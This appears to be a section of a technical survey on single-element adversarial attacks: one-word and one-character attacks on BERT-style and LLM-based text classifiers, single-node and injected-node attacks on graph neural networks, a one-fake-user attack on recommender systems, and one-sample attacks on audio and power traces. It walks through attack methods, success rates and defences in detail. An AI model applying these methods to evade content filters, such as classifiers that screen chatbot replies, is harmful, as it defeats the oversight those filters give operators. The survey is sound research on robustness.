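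κ(w) = (sentences that word w can flip) / (all sentences)

ρ = (sentence–word pairs with no flip at any position) / (all sentence–word pairs)

So κ describes one word and ρ describes the whole classifier. Suppose a news classifier has four sentences to label and a vocabulary of five words:

| Sentence | Linux | goal | bank | Tuesday | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business 1 | flip | flip | – | – | – |
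| Business 2 | flip | – | – | – | – |
| Sport | flip | – | flip | – | – |
| Technology | – | – | flip | – | – |
| κ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the 20 pairs are flips, so ρ is 14/20, or 70%. The average κ is 30%, and ρ is always 1 minus this average because both are calculated by counting the same flips.

Attacks can usually succeed even when ρ is high. Here ρ is 70%, but every sentence has at least one word that flips its classification, so an attacker who can try all five words always succeeds. The success rate depends only on whether each sentence has such a word, while ρ also depends on how many it has.

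### Estimating κ without trying every word

Testing every substitution took 197 hours of computing for about 1,000 news texts and 115 hours for about 1,000 reviews. Xu and colleagues therefore also built a faster method that uses the gradient to decide what to try first.

The program hides one word at a time behind a neutral placeholder, which gives 20 masked copies of a 20-word sentence. For each copy it computes the probability of the true class and the gradient with respect to the placeholder's embedding. It then estimates the effect of putting word w there:

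estimated log-probability = log f(y | masked copy) + gradient · (e_w − e_mask)

Here f(y | masked copy) is the probability of the true class y, and e_w and e_mask are the embeddings of the word and the placeholder. If the masked copy has a log-probability of −0.1 (a probability of 90%) and the second term is −1.5 for "Linux", the estimated log-probability is −1.6 (a probability of 20%). With four classes, a true class below 25% cannot be the most probable class.

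The program tests the most promising substitutions on the classifier until a set number fail in a row (512 by default). It then makes a second pass, starting with the words that have changed the classifier's label for the most other sentences of the same class. For a movie review, this takes about 12,000 queries.

The gradient was a poor guide to single pixels, but here it only sets the order of the tests, and the method counts a flip only when the classifier's output changes. It can miss flips but can't report false ones, so it gives a lower limit for κ and an upper limit for ρ. For BERT, it estimated ρ at 91.5% on news and 86.4% on reviews, while the exhaustive search gave 90.9% and 83.8%. If both used the same sentences, the faster method found about 93% of the flips on news and 84% on reviews.

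### Attacking with the strongest words

The attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries them at every position, which gives 1,000 candidates for a 20-word sentence. It tests candidates in random order until it has found 50 that flip the label or has run out. It then picks the one with the best score for similarity and fluency:

score = 3 × similarity − 20 × (perplexity of the new sentence / perplexity of the original)

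Similarity compares two embeddings of the whole sentence, and perplexity measures how unexpected a language model finds the text. With these weights, a 15% rise in perplexity is penalized as much as a fall in similarity from 1 to 0, so the choice depends mostly on fluency. But the attack counts as successful only if the similarity is above 0.8.

Estimating κ requires the classifier's gradients, but an attacker who already has the finished word list needs only the classifier's outputs. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could leak the list. An attack on a movie review using the list took about 470 queries, compared with 1,460 for CLARE, an earlier attack that can change several words.

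Xu and colleagues tested BERT and two related models, distilBERT and RoBERTa, on four datasets: news topics (AG), two sets of movie reviews (MR and SST2) and hate speech. The table gives the success rate of the single-word attack on correctly classified test sentences, before and after the defence they propose.

| Dataset | BERT | distilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 82.7% → 33.7% | 89.9% → 43.1% | 78.7% → 14.9% |
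| MR | 93.5% → 61.8% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 85.9% → 26.9% |
| SST2 | 82.1% → 68.8% | 85.1% → 73.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% → 64.4% | 94.2% → 68.4% | 86.1% → 32.3% |

Earlier attacks had often changed only one word, although they weren't designed to. CLARE did so in 66% of its successful examples on movie reviews and 39% on news. If only single-word changes count as successes, CLARE's success rate against BERT on news was 33%, compared with 83% for the attack designed to change one word.

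### Are a few words responsible?

In the exhaustive test of BERT, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the news texts and 12.4% of the movie reviews. The average κ was 9.1% on news and 16.2% on reviews. The study's usual vocabulary has about 20,000 words, excluding punctuation and word fragments, so about 1,800 of them could flip an average news text and about 3,200 could flip an average review.

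Some words are much stronger than average. For the top 0.1% of words, Xu and colleagues report a κ of 38.7% on news and 49.4% on reviews. They describe these figures as maximums, but "Linux" alone reached 49% on news, so 38.7% is more likely the minimum for this group. Seven of the ten strongest words on news were about technology. A business story doesn't become a technology story because it mentions Linux once, so the classifier has probably learned to rely too much on that word.

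Chandler (2025) writes in the MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all the flips. This seems to confuse the share of flips with the share of sentences that a strong word can flip. Even if every word in the top 0.1% flipped every sentence, those words would account for only 1.1% of all flips on news and 0.6% on reviews. Blocking a short list of dangerous words would stop this attack, which uses 50 of them, but would leave nearly all the harmful substitutions available.

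### Training on altered sentences

The defence, SP-Defense, trains the classifier further on altered sentences that keep their original labels. It alters them in three ways:

- It replaces a random word with another random word.
- It uses the gradient to pick the single substitution expected to do the most harm. To save time, it computes this gradient once on the original sentence instead of once for every masked copy.
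- It uses words that are much more common in other classes, including words missing from the classifier's own vocabulary, which an attacker might still use.

The defence lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 30 percentage points on BERT and 21 on distilBERT. It worked best on news and did not help in two of the 12 cases. Accuracy on unaltered sentences usually fell by less than one point and sometimes rose.

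The paper's headline gain in ρ is less impressive because it was measured on training sentences. For BERT on the MR reviews, ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training sentences but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test sentences. Averaged over the four datasets, the gain was 14.6 points on training sentences and 8.7 on test sentences. The classifier apparently learned, in part, to resist changes to the specific sentences it trained on.

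### Does the sentence still mean the same?

κ and ρ count every flip, including those where the label should change. On movie reviews, the strongest words were mostly negative ones such as "never". Putting "never" into a favourable review can make it unfavourable, and a classifier that then changes its label has made no mistake. A ρ of 100% would therefore be a bad sign in sentiment analysis, since such a classifier would ignore even words that reverse the meaning.

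Xu and colleagues asked people to check 100 altered sentences from each of two datasets. For the single-word attack on BERT, the checkers judged that the original label still fitted in 87% of answers on news and 93% on reviews. If these rates held for all successful attacks, about 72% of news texts and 87% of reviews would have a valid one-word adversarial example. These estimates are probably too high, because the checkers saw only sentences on which two other attacks had also succeeded, and these may be unusually easy to flip.

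The sentences were less convincing as English, with average fluency scores of 3.4 on news and 3.5 on reviews, where 3 means understandable with some grammar errors and 5 means no grammar errors. These scores are rough, because the two people who rated each news text differed by 1.6 points on average. The study didn't measure how many sentences passed on label, meaning and fluency together.

Keeping a text's correct label is also easier than keeping its meaning. Replacing "bank" with "Linux" in a business report may change the facts without changing the topic. The altered sentence still counts as an adversarial example, but it would be useless to someone trying to get a specific false claim past a misinformation filter.

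Single-word attacks succeed far less often under stricter rules about meaning. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) required a replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and did not allow changes to very common words such as "the". Under these rules, replacing one or two words changed the label for only 2% of the sentences that a small convolutional network for movie reviews had classified correctly. In one negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the label to positive.

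Yang and colleagues measured how many synonym swaps a text can withstand. They call this number the robustness radius, an L0 limit counted in words. With five synonyms per word, a 20-word text has at most 100 one-word versions, and a program can check them all. For r swaps in a text of n words with v synonyms each, the number of versions with exactly r swaps is at most

C(n, r) × vʳ

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions. Four swaps in 20 words already give about 3 million versions. The table shows the share of texts for which no combination of swaps changed BERT's label.

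| Words replaced, at most | MR reviews, 20 words on average | IMDB reviews, 215 words on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 32.5% | not measured |

The program tried every allowed swap, stopping only if one succeeded, so these figures don't depend on luck in the search. They do depend on the synonym list, which may include words that don't fit the sentence or omit harmless replacements. The paper gives a sample of 200 texts, which fits the MR figures but can't produce the exact IMDB percentages.

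Swapping one word changed the classifier's label slightly less often in longer reviews, even though they have about ten times as many places to make a swap. Each word is a smaller part of a long text, and this seems to matter more than the greater number of words to choose from.

Most texts had some combination of word changes that fooled the classifier, but such combinations were rare among the possible changes to each text. Yang and colleagues found an adversarial example for 89.9% of the IMDB reviews they attacked, usually by changing several words. But when they replaced up to a quarter of the words at random, BERT kept the correct label more than 90% of the time on 91% of reviews. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary variation in wording well and still fail against someone who searches for changes that fool it.

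### Changing a single character

A misspelling usually leaves the meaning intact, which avoids the main problem with word swaps. HotFlip was one of the first methods to look for harmful characters using gradients. To estimate the effect of replacing character a with character b, it subtracts one derivative of the loss from another:

estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

J is the loss, and x_a and x_b are the input numbers that indicate whether a or b is at that position. One gradient computation can rank every possible replacement in the text.

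In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a story about Soweto "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence, instead of "World" with 57%. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not report a success rate for single-character changes. Their overall success rate on news was 98%, but those attacks could change up to 10% of the characters. Successful attacks changed 4.2% on average, or about eight characters in a text of 200. The changes barely affected people's accuracy: they labelled 87.5% of the original texts correctly and 85.7% of the altered ones.

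The classifier in this test built its representation of each word from the word's letters, so a typo could move that representation close to an unrelated word's. For example, "loral", a misspelling of "local", ended up near "moral". A classifier that looks up whole words would instead treat an unfamiliar spelling as an unknown word.

Later attacks needed fewer changes. The attack in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fooled BERT on 98.5% of news texts by inserting, deleting or replacing an average of 3.7 characters. The standard deviation was 3.1, so many texts probably needed only one or two edits while a few needed many more. Spelling correctors stopped such attacks only if the attacker followed certain rules, and dropping a single rule could raise the success rate from 1% to 98%. Training against word swaps didn't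 help either, and made one classifier slightly easier to fool with character edits.

For some texts, researchers can also prove that no single typo can change the label. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate the most that one edit can reduce the margin. If that limit is 0.4 and the margin is 1.0, two edits can't flip the label. They trained convolutional classifiers for this purpose and could guarantee a correct label for 38.8% of news texts after any one edit and 13.9% after any two. The real shares may be much higher, because the calculation assumes the worst case in every layer.

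### Classifiers built from large language models

A large language model can classify text without special training. The user gives it an instruction and the text, and a program converts its answer into a label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls this a zero-shot classifier and counts an altered sentence as adversarial only if it keeps its original meaning. If the service returns only the answer, the attacker can't see how close the model came to choosing another label, which makes the search for an adversarial sentence harder.

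The 2024 character attack also succeeded on more than 95% of texts against classifiers based on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two language models from 2023. It could change several characters per text, so this result doesn't show how often changing one is enough. Xu and colleagues left large language models for later work, and their single-word success rates may not apply to current ones. Trying 600,000 substitutions per sentence would take far more computation with a large model than with BERT.

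Smaller classifiers still matter because companies use them to check what chatbots write. In Chandler's example, a bank screens each reply for anything that might count as financial advice before the customer sees it.

### Looking for a pixel like "Linux"

Replacing one word with "Linux" could change the classification of 49% of the news texts, if the attacker chose which word to replace in each text. The closest equivalent for pictures would be to fix one colour and let the attacker choose the pixel. Su and colleagues searched for a new colour and position for every picture, so their success rates don't show how many pictures any one colour could cause to be misclassified.

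In the tumour-slide attacks by Korpihalkola and colleagues, a pure yellow pixel hid dividing cells from the classifier in 2,214 of 5,343 patches. Yellow's κ on this set is therefore at least 41%, not far below that of "Linux". But all these patches belonged to one class, and the attack almost never worked in the other direction, so the figure would be about half as high on a set with equal numbers of both classes.

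For ordinary pictures, trying each extreme colour at every pixel would give κ for each colour. Most colours will probably have less consistent effects than words do, because a yellow pixel, for example, can be part of a bird, a car or a ship. "Linux" has the same embedding in every sentence and appears mainly in technology stories, so a classifier can learn to associate it strongly with one class.

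Text attackers can also choose the whole change in advance. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes grammatical phrases meant to make a classifier label negative reviews as positive, regardless of the rest of the text. Such triggers usually contain several words, according to Xu and colleagues. The equivalent one-pixel attack would have to work with the same colour at the same position in many different pictures, which is more restrictive than fixing only the colour.

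## Graphs: changing or adding a single node

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations or accounts joined by friendships. Graph classifiers often label a node partly by its neighbours, so an attacker can change a node's label without touching that node. In one study, editing a random nearby node lowered a classifier's accuracy by 4 to 21 percentage points. In another, adding one new node with a single link left 95% to 100% of the attacked nodes with a wrong label. But a node can carry hundreds of numbers, so changing one node is usually a much larger change than altering one pixel.

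### How a graph neural network labels a node

In node classification, the classifier receives the whole graph and the correct labels of some nodes, and predicts the labels of the rest. In Cora, a common test set, the nodes are 2,708 research papers, the edges are citations between them, and the labels are seven subjects. Each paper has 1,433 features, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary, with a value of 1 if the paper contains the word and 0 if it doesn't.

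A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours and applies learned weights to the result. The simplest way to combine them is to take an average. For a node with four neighbours, the average covers five nodes, so changing one neighbour's value by δ moves the average by δ/5. With 99 neighbours, the same change moves it by only δ/100. Nodes with few neighbours are therefore the easiest targets, but a large enough δ can still shift the average for a node with many. With maximum pooling, one extreme value can set the result regardless of how many neighbours the node has.

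Many networks repeat this step once, so nodes two links away also affect the target. If every node has four neighbours and none of these are linked to each other, a change of δ in a direct neighbour moves the target's value by 2δ/25 after two rounds of averaging. The change reaches the target through both the target's own first average and the neighbour's. A change of δ two links away has only one route, so it moves the value by δ/25.

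The graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used design, replaces the plain average with weights that depend on the number of links:

weight of neighbour u for node v = 1 / √(dᵤ × dᵥ)

where d is a node's number of links plus one. If the target has four neighbours, a neighbour with no other links gets a weight of 1/√10, or 0.32, while one with 19 links gets 1/√100, or 0.10. A new account with a single link can therefore influence its neighbour more than a well-connected one can.

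### Editing one existing node

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) found that a few changes to features and links could mislead node classifiers, and that the same changes also misled other models. *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) limited the attacker to one node other than the target. In the paper's example, a social-network user writes a post that changes how the classifier labels someone else.

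The basic attack starts from a random node within the target's reach and uses the gradient to choose which features to change in up to 20 steps. It could change about 14 words on Cora and 37 on CiteSeer, another citation graph. It could change 25 word frequencies on PubMed and 1,000 on a graph of Twitter users. The table shows the accuracy of a two-layer GCN under different versions of the attack.

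| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average links per node | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 45.6 |
| No attack | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Features of a random node | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Features of a random node that is not a neighbour | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Features of the neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| One link of a random node | 70.5% | 48.2% | 59.7% | 82.7% |
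| One link anywhere in the graph | 29.7% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 82.0% |

Most of this fits the averaging example. Attacks through direct neighbours did more damage than attacks through nodes farther away, and adding or removing one link hardly mattered on Twitter, where the average node has about 46 links. Editing the features of a well-chosen neighbour still worked there, probably because the limits on the edits were loose. Finkelshtein and colleagues wanted the changes to stay within what is normal for a node, but on Twitter the attack could change about twice as many words as an average node uses, each by up to 11 times the typical value.

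The paper's abstract also claims that an attacker can make the network give any target node a chosen label, even by editing an arbitrary node. The targeted results are much weaker. On a GCN, editing a random node's features produced the chosen label in only 9% to 22% of attempts, and editing the least-connected neighbour's features did so in 17% to 31%. The rate reached 59% to 80% only when the attacker could change any link in the graph.

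### A stricter test of single changes

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-ran seven attacks in more than 453,000 experiments. They counted only nodes that the network had classified correctly, and they included nodes with many links, which are harder to attack and which earlier evaluations tended to leave out. When allowed to change one link or one feature, the best attack on a GCN succeeded on 32% of the nodes tested on Cora and 35% on Citeseer. A simple method that used no gradients succeeded on 13% and 15%.

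The comparable figures for Finkelshtein and colleagues' best one-link attack are much higher, with about 63% of the correct predictions removed on Cora and 83% on CiteSeer. That attack used the gradients of the network under attack, while the attackers in the benchmark generally had to work from a substitute network. The choice of target nodes also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the gradients alone helped.

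GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, cut the attacks' success rates in the benchmark to 6–8% on Cora and 3–5% on Citeseer. Ngo and colleagues did not test it against attacks designed to get around it. Several defences for images and point clouds looked strong until researchers tested them against attacks of that kind.

Other defences had mixed results against feature edits in tests by Finkelshtein and colleagues, who nevertheless conclude that robust networks are as vulnerable as an ordinary GCN. Under the random-node attack, a GCN trained for robustness lost 5 points of accuracy on Cora, compared with 9 for the ordinary one. Soft Medoid GCN lost 30. It replaces the average of the neighbours with a value close to the most central one, which should limit the effect of outliers, but perhaps the edits were too small to make the attacker's node an outlier.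 Median pooling in PointNet had a similar weakness against many small shifts.

Adversarial training didn't help either. When the attack went through the least-connected neighbour on PubMed, the ordinary network's accuracy was 66.0%, and that of a network trained on altered nodes was 64.8%. The training set had only 60 labelled nodes, which the authors suspect were too few for the network to generalise from.

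### Adding a new node

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* that editing an existing node usually requires access to the database that stores the graph. This objection holds for other people's accounts and for published papers, but less well for attackers who edit their own accounts, as in the social-network example. They instead add one node with one link after the neural network has been trained, and leave everything else unchanged.

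The program starts with arbitrary features and a provisional link for the new node. It then runs the altered graph through a network and adjusts the features and the link to lower the target's margin. On graphs of Reddit posts and Amazon products, each feature had to stay between the lowest and highest values already in the graph. On Citeseer, a graph of papers, the new node could contain no more words than the existing paper with the most words.

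With one added node and one link, this attack left 100% of nodes misclassified on Reddit, 98.6% on the product graph and 95.0% on Citeseer. These rates include nodes that the GCN already got wrong, which made up 8% to 22% of the test nodes. When the new Citeseer node could have only an average number of words, 87% of test nodes were misclassified, so at least 83% of the test nodes that the GCN had classified correctly must have changed label.

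Each attack took 1.17 seconds. Tao and colleagues also trained a second network, G-NIA, that produced the harmful node directly in 0.0025 seconds and worked nearly as well. They then tested whether the attacks transfer between models by building each node against a GCN and trying it on two other networks, GAT and APPNP. The table shows the share of nodes misclassified.

| | Reddit | Products | Citeseer |
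|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, no attack | 8.5% | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| GAT, node built for GCN | 94.6% | 95.0% | 36.5% |
| APPNP, no attack | 6.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| APPNP, node built for GCN | 99.9% | 99.1% | 28.9% |

Transfer was almost complete when the attacker could set every feature to any value in the allowed range, and weak when the attacker could only choose a limited number of words. The networks were apparently trained on the same nodes, which may have made transfer easier than it would be against an unknown system.

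Tao and colleagues call the added node "imperceptible and undetectable", but they base this on plots of four examples in which the node lies among the ordinary nodes. They left tests against detectors and robust networks for later work.

### Attacks that only query the network

*Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a targeted black-box version, G²-SNIA. It links an empty node to the target and adds one word at a time. After each word, it queries the network and receives a reward equal to the rise in the log-probability of the chosen label. A rise in probability from 10% to 20% gives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. G²-SNIA learns by trial and error which words to add for different targets and labels.

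The new node could have as many words as any existing node, up to 54 on Citeseer. Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 target nodes on each of three citation graphs, trying to make four types of network assign each possible label to each target. Average success ranged from 55% to 88%. These averages count nodes that already had the chosen label as successes. Since every label was tried on every node, such cases make up exactly one in seven on Cora, one in six on Citeseer and one in four on DBLP. Without them, the range is about 47% to 85%.

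The attack needs many queries to learn. Chen and colleagues estimate that it outperformed the best competing attack against the GCN on Citeseer after about 21 attempts for each pair of node and label. Each attempt adds 54 words, with a query after each word. That comes to more than 1,000 queries per pair and over six million in total, which the owner of an online service would probably notice.

An attacker can avoid most of those queries by building the node against a substitute network. Chen and colleagues used an older attack to compare this approach with direct access to the target's gradients. Using a substitute lowered average success by 1 to 15 percentage points, with the largest drop on Citeseer, from 62% to 47% against a deeper network called GCNII. Injected nodes transferred fairly well in these tests even though they consisted only of words. The higher word limit may explain part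 of the difference from Tao and colleagues' Citeseer results, but the networks and attacks also differed.

Newer work reports similar or higher rates. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) also limits the attack to one new node and one link, and steers the new node's features towards the average of the target's second most likely class. It reports a misclassification rate of nearly 94% on PubMed. Finkelshtein and colleagues had found a similar effect in a side experiment, where adding one node cut PubMed accuracy from 78.5% to 10.1%. The 2026 benchmark covered only changes to the existing graph, so it does not independently test these injection rates.

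*PEANUT* (2026) describes an injection attack that needs no substitute network or training but does need access to the target network's internal description of each node. The attack worked better against networks that rely more on a node's immediate neighbours, as one would expect from the averaging example.

### How much is one node?

Tao and colleagues trace their work back to the one-pixel attack, which they credit with starting research on such extremely limited attacks. Other papers on graph attacks are less directly connected to it. Finkelshtein and colleagues don't cite the one-pixel paper, and neither do Chen and colleagues, who build on Tao's work.

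An attacker can also change much more in one node than in one pixel. A pixel holds three numbers, while a node in the Reddit graph holds 602, about as many as 200 pixels or a fifth of a CIFAR-10 picture. On Citeseer, there are about 10¹²¹ ways to choose 54 of the 3,703 words for a new node, compared with 1.7 × 10¹⁰ one-pixel versions of a CIFAR-10 picture.

One node is only about 0.04% of the nodes in the Cora graph, but a graph neural network bases each label mainly on a small neighbourhood. If the target has four neighbours and an attacker adds a fifth, the new node makes up a sixth of the plain average over the target and its neighbours. The attacker can therefore place hundreds of chosen feature values where they have the most influence.

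A single changed link or word is a closer match for a single pixel than a whole node is. The 2026 benchmark found success rates of 13% to 35% for such changes on Cora and Citeseer, compared with 23% to 35% for one pixel on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much, but it suggests that the near-perfect injection rates are due in large part to the size of a node. Even a single added link brings in all the features of the node at the other end, so it isn't a small change in every sense.

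Outside an experiment, the attacker may also have to produce real content with the chosen features, such as a post or a product description. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) addresses this problem by using language models to attack at the level of text.

### One fake user in a recommender system

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) applies the idea of a single-element attack to recommender systems. A shop's ratings form a graph that links users to items. The attacker adds one fake user who rates up to 50 items, chosen so that the system recommends a particular product to other people. Unlike the node attacks above, this attack poisons the training data, so the system learns from the fake ratings.

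Huang and Li tested seven recommender models on three datasets and measured how many users had the promoted item among their top 50 recommendations. With one fake user, the share ranged from 0.7% to 64%. In 16 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, the share was at least half of what the best earlier method achieved with 50 fake users.

The paper doesn't report how often the systems recommended the item before the attack, so some of these recommendations may not be due to the fake user. On one model, the share was already 30% with a fake user whose ratings were random, compared with 48% with the designed one.

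A single fake user may also be easier to spot than the paper's title suggests. In the dataset of car products, the average user had rated seven items, so a profile with 50 ratings would stand out. Huang and Li tested detection only with groups of fake users because they considered a single one too hard to find.

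## Sound and sensor signals: changing a single sample

There seems to be no convincing published case of one changed sample fooling a speech or sound classifier. In the one direct test, the attack fooled the classifier on at most 0.19% of clips of emotional speech. That test allowed only faint changes, so it doesn't show whether a large one would work. Changing one sample does work on at least one kind of sensor signal, the power drawn by an encryption chip. On short time series, the best-documented attack changes 20 time steps.

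### How little of a recording one sample is

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each between −1 and 1, that trace the sound wave. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, one second has 16,000 samples. One sample is 0.006% of a one-second clip, whereas one pixel is 0.098% of a 32 by 32 picture.

The linear calculation used earlier for pixels shows how much a classifier would have to depend on that one sample. Suppose shifting every value by some minimum amount would change the label, and one value can move 50 times that far. To change the label alone, that value must account for at least 2% (1/50) of the total gradient.

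| Input | Elements | Share of one element | Multiple of the average share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sensor series | 100 | 1% | 2 |
| 32×32 picture | 1,024 | 0.098% | 20 |
| One second of speech | 16,000 | 0.006% | 320 |
| Six seconds of speech | 96,000 | 0.001% | 1,920 |

The ratio of 50 is an assumption, and real networks aren't linear. But for the attack to work on a longer recording, the classifier has to depend more heavily on one instant, and there is little reason to expect that of a network trained on speech.

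### The test on emotional speech

Su and colleagues had left speech to future work. In *STAA-Net*, Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024) adapted the one-pixel attack to sound to compare it with their own attack. They targeted two networks that label a speaker's emotion from the raw audio samples. Emo18 is a small network trained from scratch, while wav2vec 2.0 is about 70 times as large and had already been trained on 960 hours of speech. The datasets were DEMoS, which has Italian clips with seven emotions, and IEMOCAP, which has English clips with four.

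| Clips | Largest change allowed | Success on Emo18 | Success on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMoS, validation | 0.05 | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| DEMoS, test | 0.05 | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| IEMOCAP, validation | 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.19% |
| IEMOCAP, test | 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The highest rate, 0.19%, is two of 1,031 clips. In the few successful attacks on DEMoS, the change averaged about a seventieth of the clip's loudest sample. Those clips must have been so close to a class boundary that almost any change could have moved them across it. Clips altered to fool one network rarely fooled the others either, with rates between zero and 0.19%.

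The attack failed, but it was much weaker than the attack on pictures. On CIFAR-10, the original attack changed the pixel's value by about half its range. The same change to an audio sample would be 1.0, which is 20 times the limit on DEMoS and 100 times the limit on IEMOCAP. Chang and colleagues set these limits to keep the changes hard to hear. But a speaker still sounds angry or sad when the recording has a click in it, so an audible change would also be a valid attack, and nobody tested one that could set the sample to any value.

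The search was also short, running for at most 20 steps compared with up to 100 generations in the original attack. Even with the 400 candidates that Su and colleagues used, it would have tried about 8,400 changes in a clip with 96,000 positions.

The researchers repeated recordings shorter than six seconds to fill that length, which made the attack even harder. The average DEMoS recording lasts 2.86 seconds, so a typical input contained each moment about twice, and the attack altered only one copy.

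### Sparse attacks that change thousands of samples

Chang and colleagues proposed a sparse attack that still changes thousands of samples per clip. They trained a second network to generate the perturbation, keeping the positions and sizes of the changes separate, as in sPGD. On the DEMoS test clips, the attack fooled Emo18 78.5% of the time by altering 6.25% of the samples, or 6,000 per clip. At its sparsest, it altered 3.1% of the samples in the IEMOCAP validation clips, about 4,300 per clip, and fooled wav2vec 2.0 on 53% of the clips.

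Some of the successes in the main results may not be due to the perturbation. In one of the paper's own checks, the generator produced a perturbation of all zeros, but the paper still reports that it fooled Emo18 on 12.86% of the DEMoS test clips. The one-sample rates are so close to zero that such false successes can't have inflated them much.

Chang and colleagues believed they were the first to explore sparse attacks on audio. *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2021) had already described one, but that attack limits how many wavelet coefficients change, not how many samples. Each coefficient controls a short wave that spans many samples, so changing one coefficient alters many samples.

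*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes an earlier attack on speech that used the opposite of the one-pixel design. It added faint noise to a clip by changing only the least significant bits of some of its samples. The targeted attack succeeded 87% of the time, and 89% of listeners' judgements stayed the same.

### What one sample does to a spectrogram

All four networks in the emotion test read raw samples, but many audio classifiers first compute a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, multiplies each frame by a window that fades out at both ends, and computes one value per frequency:

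X[k] = Σₙ w[n] × x[n] × e^(−2πikn/N)

Here x[n] is the nth sample in the frame, w[n] is its window weight, N is the frame length and k is the frequency's number. If an attacker changes sample m by a, only one term of the sum changes:

ΔX[k] = a × w[m] × e^(−2πikm/N)

The last factor always has a magnitude of 1, so changing one sample adds a component of the same magnitude, |a| × w[m], to every frequency in the frame. Depending on its phase, this component can strengthen or weaken the original signal at that frequency.

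How much this matters depends on the rest of the sound. This example uses a frame of 400 samples (25 milliseconds at 16 kHz) with a Hann window, a common choice whose weights rise smoothly from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0. The weights add up to 200, and their squares add up to 150. A steady tone of height A therefore has a magnitude of 100 × A at its own frequency, while noise with an average (root-mean-square) level of σ has a typical magnitude of σ × √150 at every frequency. The sound levels in the table are assumed, and the altered sample is in the middle of the frame, where its weight is 1. A rise of 20 decibels (dB) means ten times the magnitude.

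| Sound at that frequency | Magnitude before | After a change of 0.05 | After a change of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tone in the voice, height 0.1 | 10 | Within 0.05 dB | −0.9 to +0.8 dB |
| Weak tone, height 0.001 | 0.1 | −6.0 to +3.5 dB | +19 to +21 dB |
| Background noise, level 0.001 | 0.012 | +10 to +14 dB | About +38 dB |

Changing one sample, even by half its range, hardly affects the loud frequencies in a voice. It greatly changes the quiet ones, and would do the same to a pause between words. Many classifiers use the logarithm of the spectrogram, which gives a tenfold rise the same weight in quiet and loud frequencies. These classifiers could be more sensitive to a single sample than networks that read the waveform, but the emotion test can't show whether they are.

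Changing one sample also affects a larger share of the spectrogram than of the recording. If a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, one second of sound gives 98 frames, and each sample falls in two or three of them. Changing one sample, or 0.006% of the total, therefore alters every value in 2% to 3% of the spectrogram's columns, which is more like drawing a vertical line through a picture than changing one pixel.

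If such a spike is large enough, a listener hears it as a click, most easily in a pause. The audibility measure Chang and colleagues used can't capture this, because it compares only the clip's loudest sample with the largest change. A spike of 0.05 gets the same value whether it comes during a shout or a silence in the same clip, and so does a shift of 0.05 to all 96,000 samples.

An attacker could instead treat the spectrogram as a picture and change one of its values. This is a different attack because the frames overlap and no sample corresponds to just one value. Results for one representation may not carry over to the other, as happened in a study of brain signals. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that detect epilepsy from maps of electrical activity across the scalp. Inspired partly by the one-pixel attack, they used differential evolution to choose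 which moments and electrodes to alter. Up to 80% of the altered signals fooled networks that took the maps as input, but at most 1% fooled networks that took the raw signal. A modified version of the attack reached 64% on the raw-signal networks. All these attacks changed more than one value.

### One sample in a chip's power trace

A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, so someone who measures it during encryption can try to work out the secret key. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks*, trained networks to do this and then looked for ways to protect the key by fooling them.

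Each recording, or trace, had 5,200 samples from the first round of AES, a standard encryption method. The network had to predict one bit of an intermediate result from the trace. In the paper's example, it correctly chose 0, to which it assigned a probability of 81%. Changing only the 440th sample lowered that probability to 43%, so the network chose 1. The researchers then used differential evolution to change one sample in each of 60,000 traces, and report that the network generally assigned the wrong label with more than 95% confidence. They don't give the share of attacks that succeeded.

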